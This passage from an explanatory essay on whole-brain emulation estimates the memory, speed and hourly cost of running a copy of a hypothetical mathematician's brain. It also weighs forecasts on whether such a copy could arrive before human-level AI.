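| Every synapse, mostly half precision | 3.5 PB | 43,750 | 12,200 |
| About 57% of synapses | 2 PB | 25,000 | 6,900 |
| About 29% of synapses | 1 PB | 12,500 | 3,500 |

Half precision is probably safe for most of the data, although slow learning accumulates many tiny changes that rounding could erase. If the company kept the learning data at full precision, the figure in the second row would rise to about 4.5 petabytes. Deleting synapses is riskier, and according to the memo, nobody has tested it in a detailed brain model. A weak synapse may do little now but still be where Hallam would have learned something next year. It would also make little sense to spend billions of dollars tracing her connections and then delete half of them to save money on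 chips.

One existing machine, the American supercomputer El Capitan, could just about hold all of her in its fast memory of a little over 5.4 petabytes. But memory has grown much more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues find that El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

### How fast she could think

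The simulation advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and each step depends on the one before. A chip can't start the next step until it receives data on which neurons on other chips have just fired, so every chip has to wait for the slowest. With 20,000 chips, each one simulates 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them. At normal speed, each step can take 100 microseconds. At five times normal speed, it can take 20, which leaves about 9 for synapses and messages. At ten times normal speed, it can take only 10, which is too short to update the neurons.

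The memo therefore puts the limit at about five times normal speed, but its own memory figures suggest this is optimistic. When a neuron fires, the program has to look up thousands of synapses scattered across many chips. With 57% of the synapses kept and each receiving one spike a second, the program has to move about 6 petabytes a second to run at normal speed. In theory 20,000 H100s can move 60 petabytes a second, but scattered lookups usually achieve only 10 to 30% of the maximum, or 6 to 18 petabytes a second. Hallam could then think at one to three times her old speed.

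Hanson's typical em, at a thousand times normal speed, would have a tenth of a microsecond per step, in which light travels 30 metres. Distant chips could partly get around this limit by exchanging messages less often, since spikes between distant parts of the brain take a millisecond or more to arrive. At a thousand times normal speed, a millisecond becomes one microsecond, about as long as a message and its reply take on a fast network today. Hanson's speed therefore breaks no law of physics, but it would need purpose-built hardware. *Constructive community race* (2025) cites a dedicated system that ran a model of a small cortical circuit 20 times faster than real time, but that circuit has only about 80,000 neurons, roughly a millionth of Hallam's.

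### The largest simulations so far

Existing simulations at human scale run much slower than a brain. In one of the largest, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Max Schons writes in his Asimov Press essay that it covered about five minutes of brain time. At the slowest speed, that would take about ten hours.

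The model was also much simpler than Hallam's copy would be. Its neurons were single points with an average of about 600 synapses each, which Schons puts at a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Each processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, which left room for less than 5 bytes per synapse, compared with the 32 that the memo allows for a synapse that can learn. The team largely guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, which was far too coarse to show a single cell. The model's activity correlated with real brain scans at 0.75 across the cortex, but the team had adjusted the model to match such scans, and the scans average over huge numbers of neurons.

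Later projects simulate more synapses. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a simulator at the scale of 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer. Futurism's *Computer Brain* reports that a team scaled up a network on JUPITER, a European supercomputer, to the size of the cerebral cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Simulations that model each neuron in more detail still include far fewer neurons. A simulation of the mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku used 145,728 computing nodes to simulate 9 million detailed neurons.

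This shows that computers can hold and update networks of roughly the right size. None of the networks is a copy of anybody, so their speed is useful evidence about hardware but not about whether a copy would work.

### The price of an hour's thought

The memo assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour, so 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. Suppose the company wants a 2,000-word memo that would take a person three hours to write.

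| Who writes it | Cost | Prices used |
|---|---|---|
| A senior professional | $600 | $200 an hour, 2026 |
| Copy on 20,000 H100s, normal speed | $120,000 | $2 per chip-hour, 2026 |
| The same copy at five times normal speed | $24,000 | As above |
| Copy with every synapse, full precision | $375,000 | As above, 62,500 chips |
| Copy on a supercomputer the company owns | About $41,000 | $600 million for the machine, 2023, spread over five years |
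| A leading AI model | 3 to 9 cents | $10–30 per million tokens of output, 2026 |

The supercomputer figure leaves out electricity and staff. The AI figure covers only the finished text of about 3,000 tokens, and a model may generate far more tokens while it works. Even a million tokens would cost $10 to $30.

The comparison understates the cost of the copy's work because it assumes that she works every hour she runs. If she works eight hours a day and spends the rest sleeping and resting, each hour of work costs three times as much, and the company pays $320,000 for a night's sleep. The company could avoid that by restarting the rested Monday-morning Hallam every few hours, but she would forget whatever she had just worked out.

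At these prices Hanson's economy would never start. An employer who pays a person $200 an hour could rent 100 H100s for the same money, but each copy needs 20,000. The 100 H100s together have 8 terabytes of memory, less than half a bit for each of Hallam's synapses. Chip supply would also limit the number of ems. One forecast puts the world's stock of AI computing at the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026, enough to run 2,000 ems.

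This could change if some of the assumptions are wrong. If Carlsmith's central estimate were enough to run Hallam herself, 15 H100s could do it at their ordinary speed for $30 an hour, and the copy would be cheaper than the living woman. A program that small couldn't store her synapses individually, so the company would have to find a much shorter description of what they do, perhaps by training a smaller network on the copy. But if neurons need 500 compartments instead of five, updating the neurons would take about 450,000 H100s.

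The price of memory matters as much as the science. If it fell as fast as supercomputer memory grew between the Earth Simulator and El Capitan, closing a gap of 40 to 200 times would take 12 to 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues think the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of experimental data, and that hardware is a smaller problem. If that holds for humans, chips will have had time to get cheaper before anyone has a Hallam to run. But AI models would run on the same cheaper chips, so running her might come to cost no more than a human's wages and still always cost more than using AI.

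Some work is worth paying for even at this price. The ten copies that raised the chance of solving Hallam's problem from 30% to 97% would cost about $288 million for a month, while hiring ten living number theorists would cost well under $1 million. The company would choose the copies only if it had good reason to think that no other person or machine was likely to have her idea.

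## Whether the copy could come before advanced AI

The company would accept those drawbacks only if no other machine was likely to have Hallam's idea. But by the time anyone can copy her, a machine that could have it may well exist, because copying a brain takes very capable technology, including AI. A copied mind therefore presupposes advanced technology, whatever the copy itself can do. If AI as capable as a person comes first, nobody will need to copy Hallam to get it.

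Call a system human-level AI if it can do nearly any intellectual job about as well as a professional. The argument that it will come before the copy has four premises:

1. Tracing the wiring of a human brain requires AI, because there is far too much work for people.
2. Turning the wiring into a model that works and learns also requires AI, because researchers will have to infer most of the model's values from data.
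3. A society whose AI can do these jobs will already have human-level AI, or will get it before the copy is finished.
4. Nothing will hold AI back in the meantime.

The case that tracing the wiring would require AI is very strong, since proofreading Hallam's brain by hand would take about 300 billion hours. The need for AI in modelling is less certain. Shiu and colleagues built a useful model of a fly by tuning a single number, but they assumed that all neurons are alike. The company would almost certainly need machine learning to estimate the properties of 86 billion different neurons from pictures.

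Neither job requires human-level AI, though. PATHFINDER can assess whether a shape is a plausible neuron, but it can't write a letter. A society could in principle have excellent tracing software but no AI that could do an accountant's job competently. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether human-level AI will arrive before the copy is finished. It might come from the brain research itself or from AI companies working without any help from neuroscience.

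### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

People will be able to copy parts of Hallam's brain before they can copy all of it, and AI developers will use any part that is useful on its own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an attempt at emulation might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying anyone's brain. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had raised the same possibility in *Intelligence Explosion* (2012).

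The forum essay that calls emulation research net harmful develops this argument in the most detail. A working emulation needs many things, including cell types, circuits and slow chemical changes. Some are much harder to get than others, so researchers will have the easy ones years before the hard ones. The essay's author can imagine a project that learns nothing about the brain for the first 95% of the work and everything in the last 5%, but sees no reason to expect one.

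Researchers trying to copy a person's brain might also produce brain-inspired AI by taking shortcuts. Suppose the company has Hallam's wiring but only some of her learning rules. It could spend ten more years measuring the rest, or it could train a substitute until the program learned well. A rule that works is easier to find than the rule Hallam's neurons follow, so the company would probably end up with a capable program that became less like her as it learned.

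The company could try to avoid this by leaving out learning, but according to the essay, a frozen copy would be about as useful as an existing language model. Keeping the partial results secret might not work either, because staff change jobs, and even knowing that something is possible helps competitors.

At least one company is deliberately pursuing brain-inspired AI. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) reports that Flourish is worth $2.5 billion and hopes to build models that use much less power than large language models. According to RBC-Ukraine's *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, which relays a Wired article, the company is buying electron microscopes to study cortical columns, small units that it regards as the cortex's basic computing elements. One project is a memory system modelled on the hippocampus, which would let an AI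 model keep learning while in use. Flourish expects a full analogue of the human brain to take seven to ten years, but plans to sell its first products much sooner.

The history of AI gives less support to the by-product argument. The 2026 memo that priced an hour of the copy's thought classifies 20 major innovations in neural networks since 1958. It finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the neural network itself and the convolutional network, and was weakly connected to five. The other 13 had no connection, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The memo roughly estimates that neuroscience speeds up AI progress by about 3%, and that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

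The essay's author doesn't dispute this history, but replies that neuroscience hasn't yet produced much worth borrowing. That may be true, since nobody has worked out the brain's learning rules. But it means the argument has no past successes to support it, and experiments that put fly wiring into artificial networks have produced only modest gains so far. Brain research could lead to human-level AI, but it doesn't seem the most likely route.

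### Copying without understanding

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects brain emulation to come before advanced AI, because engineers could copy a brain if they understood its components, without a theory of how the whole produces intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom took a similar view in 2008, when emulation seemed to them achievable by extending existing technology and AI did not.

One argument for expecting the copy first is that copying a mind doesn't require a theory of intelligence. This was a good argument when most people expected AI to require one. Today's AI developers don't have such a theory. They choose a network, a large amount of data and a way to score the results, and training produces abilities that nobody fully understands. So they can also succeed without understanding intelligence, and they don't have to scan a brain.

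Understanding the components has also been harder than the argument suggests, since nobody has a validated model of even a worm's few hundred neurons. That understanding would also help people build AI without copying anyone. If a team understood Hallam's learning rules well enough to let her copy learn Italian, it could use the same rules in an ordinary neural network. Hanson could still be right that engineers will never need a theory of the whole brain, but that no longer gives emulation an advantage over AI.

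### Forecasts for emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, set out his assumptions more explicitly than most forecasters do. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain quantities at random many times and counts the outcomes. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg's program chose how much detail an emulation needs and gave the project between $1 million and $1 billion for computing. It used past trends in computer prices to work out when that budget would buy enough computing power. Serious research on scanning began at a random date within 30 years and typically took another ten. The time needed to learn how to turn a scan into a model varied much more. The emulation arrived when the last of the three technologies did:

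$$T_{\text{emulation}}=\max\left(T_{\text{hardware}},\,T_{\text{scanning}},\,T_{\text{neuroscience}}\right)$$

Needing all three delays the copy considerably. If each had an even chance of arriving by 2050, independently of the others, the chance of having all three by then would be one in eight.

Emulation arrived by 2053 in a quarter of the successful runs, by 2064 in half, and by 2080 in three quarters. It arrived before 2040 in only 2.4% of them. In another 20% of runs, computers never became good enough for emulation.

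These dates depend heavily on the projected growth of computing power, which Sandberg assumed would eventually level off. When he used an older set of price data, the median moved to 2059, but in 51% of runs computers never became good enough. When he assumed steady exponential growth instead, the median moved to 2115, because that curve did not include the faster improvement after 2000. He warns readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt", since the model mostly combines his own guesses.

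In Sandberg's runs, hardware arrived last 56% of the time, neuroscience 35% and scanning 8%. The hardware share may now be too high, because a $600 million supercomputer, which is within his budget, might already be nearly enough at the level of detail assumed for Hallam. It would not be enough if a copy had to include individual molecules, which some of his runs allow for. If hardware is ready first, there may be little warning, because a breakthrough in neuroscience could come after decades of apparently slow progress, when computers are already powerful enough to run many copies.

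Max Schons's forecast for Asimov Press, based on technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers, is earlier. He thinks a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years, which from 2026 means 2029 to 2034. If that succeeds, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which would put it between the late 2060s and the end of the century.

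Hallam considers even the late 2040s too early for a human emulation. Schons expects the first one to be generic, combining data from many people, and regards copying a particular person as a further and more speculative step. Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, plans to attempt a mouse next. But the US National Institutes of Health aims to have only the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring map by 2033, so a mouse emulation before then would probably have to be built without a complete map.

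### Forecasts for AI

AI companies have made rapid progress with no known use of brain scans, including in Hallam's field. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best AI system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected set in September 2026. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that one of the results concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of primes. Software has checked many of the proofs, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors.

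Research involves more than proofs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both of the agents' results. Two cases can't establish much, and newer models may do better. But the company wanted Hallam for her judgement about which ideas to pursue, and that judgement may be harder for AI than proving a theorem.

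On the fast view, human-level AI is only a few years away. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put this at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it evaluated in March 2026. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the length doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so reaching it from 16 hours would take

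$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16}\approx 7\ \text{doublings},$$

or 28 to 31 months, which leads to the second half of 2028. This is a simple extrapolation, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Completing half of a set of mostly software tasks is also well short of doing any professional's job. But OpenAI's target is similar. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

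*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) presents the slow view. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting events. Under the paper's demanding definition, the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also cautions, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

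| Forecast | What would exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's target | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| METR's trend, extended | AI that completes year-long tasks half the time | Second half of 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2047 to 2050, if before 2100 |
| Schons | A generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
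| Sandberg | A human emulation | 2064, with half of the successful runs between 2053 and 2080 |

The fast forecasts for AI fall before all the dates for human emulation. If they are right, human-level AI could arrive before anyone has emulated a zebrafish. The slow forecasts do overlap with the emulation dates, since Schons's date of the late 2040s is about the same as the institute's medians for AI. A copy could then come first if emulation went well and AI took somewhat longer than the experts expect. Sandberg's dates make this less likely, because only a quarter of his successful runs finish by 2053.

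The two timetables are also connected. If AI progress stalls until 2050, software for tracing neurons and fitting models will probably improve more slowly too, which would delay the copy. If human-level AI arrives in 2030, forecasts that put emulation in 2064 will probably be far too late, because the AI could work on emulation.

### The delay after human-level AI

The 2026 memo estimates that if human-level AI arrived tomorrow and soon became much better than people at research, a copy would still take at least about a year. AI could trace neurons, design experiments and write the model with almost no human help, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow, chemicals to soak into tissue and microscopes to take pictures.

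| Step | What causes the wait | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring the learning rules | Cultured neurons have to mature | 1–3 months for each batch |
| Practising on mice | Each attempt means scanning, modelling and testing | About 2 months for each attempt, at best |
| Preparing the human brain | Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue | At least several weeks |
| Imaging the human brain | The number of microscopes | A year with 16,000, or a month with 192,000 |

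Most of these steps have to happen in order. The company couldn't test a mouse emulation properly until it had some learning rules, and it would be reckless to scan Hallam before the method had worked on mice. If it forgot to label an important receptor in a mouse, it could scan another mouse, but it couldn't replace Hallam. According to the memo, all the steps might take six months if each worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion on equipment, but more than a year is more likely.

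The imaging estimate is already optimistic. It assumes microscopes 56 times faster than the one Tavakoli and colleagues used for LICONN, and existing microscopes that fast don't yet show enough detail. Factories make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so production would have to grow enormously. The microscopes are fairly simple, and the memo estimates that manufacturing them and processing the tissue would take 1,500 to 4,000 workers, or robots costing about as much.

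Testing could take longer than all the other steps. A small fault in the learning rules might not affect behaviour for a year, and according to the memo, the first copies will probably run at one to five times normal speed. The company would therefore need one to five years to check whether a copy stayed sane for five years of its own time. AI might find a faster test, perhaps by spotting faults in the synapses before they affected behaviour.

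A very advanced AI might also invent a better way to scan. According to the memo, this is unlikely because any method would have to collect petabytes of data from structures about 15 nm across, spread through an entire brain. The memo acknowledges that the search for alternatives was not thorough. But even a method that saved several months would only shorten the delay, since human-level AI would already exist.

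### What could reverse the order

A long halt to AI development would give emulation a chance to catch up, but if the halt began now, it would have to last decades. On Schons's optimistic date it would need to hold for about 22 years. Suppose it has the same chance of collapsing every year and lasts ten years on average. The chance that it survives long enough is then

$$e^{-22/10}\approx 11\%.$$

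The halt would also have to allow the specialised AI that traces neurons, or it would delay the copy as well.

Governments might instead stop AI development at around human level because they feared what more powerful systems would do. Researchers could then use the existing AI to build a copy, perhaps within a year or two. The copy would come after human-level AI but could come before anything much more capable. The memo calls this the best case for emulation, but gives only about a 1% chance that the world agrees to such a halt and that copies prove useful during it.

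Early spending would help little even then. Suppose the copy takes 12 months and work done beforehand saves Δ months. The saving matters only if the halt would otherwise have collapsed just before the copy was ready. If the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the probability of this is approximately

$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-12h}.$$

This is highest when h is 1/12, which means a halt that lasts a year on average. The memo estimates that $100 million spent in advance would save about 0.3 months, or nine days. The chance of finishing in time would then rise by at most

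$$\frac{0.3}{12e}\approx 0.9\%.$$

The saving is so small because, according to the memo, AI would quickly redo most of the earlier research and do it better. If human-level AI were poor at neuroscience, the earlier work would be worth more.

Far more funding could also allow emulation to come before advanced AI, without a halt in AI development. Fewer than 500 people work on brain emulation, and dedicated spending is probably in the tens of millions of dollars a year. Flourish raised at least five times that annual amount in a single round. Schons's figure of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation would be a small part of the hundreds of billions now going into AI each year. The memo accepts that investment on that scale would bring emulation meaningfully closer, but its author doesn't expect anyone to provide the money before human-level AI arrives.

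Money would help most with imaging, because twice as many microscopes would finish in half the time. It would less reliably speed up research into the learning rules, because nobody knows how many experiments that would take. Schons doubts that even AI will greatly speed up the whole process, because it has dozens of steps that depend on one another and on skills that take years to learn.

If partial knowledge of the brain does help AI, a large emulation budget could speed up both the copy and advanced AI. The forum essay tentatively allows an exception for mapping the brain's wiring, because researchers can do this without finding out how the brain learns. A funder who wanted the copy to come first might therefore pay for microscopes and postpone research on learning rules for as long as possible. But Hallam's copy would eventually need those rules, and AI developers could use them too.
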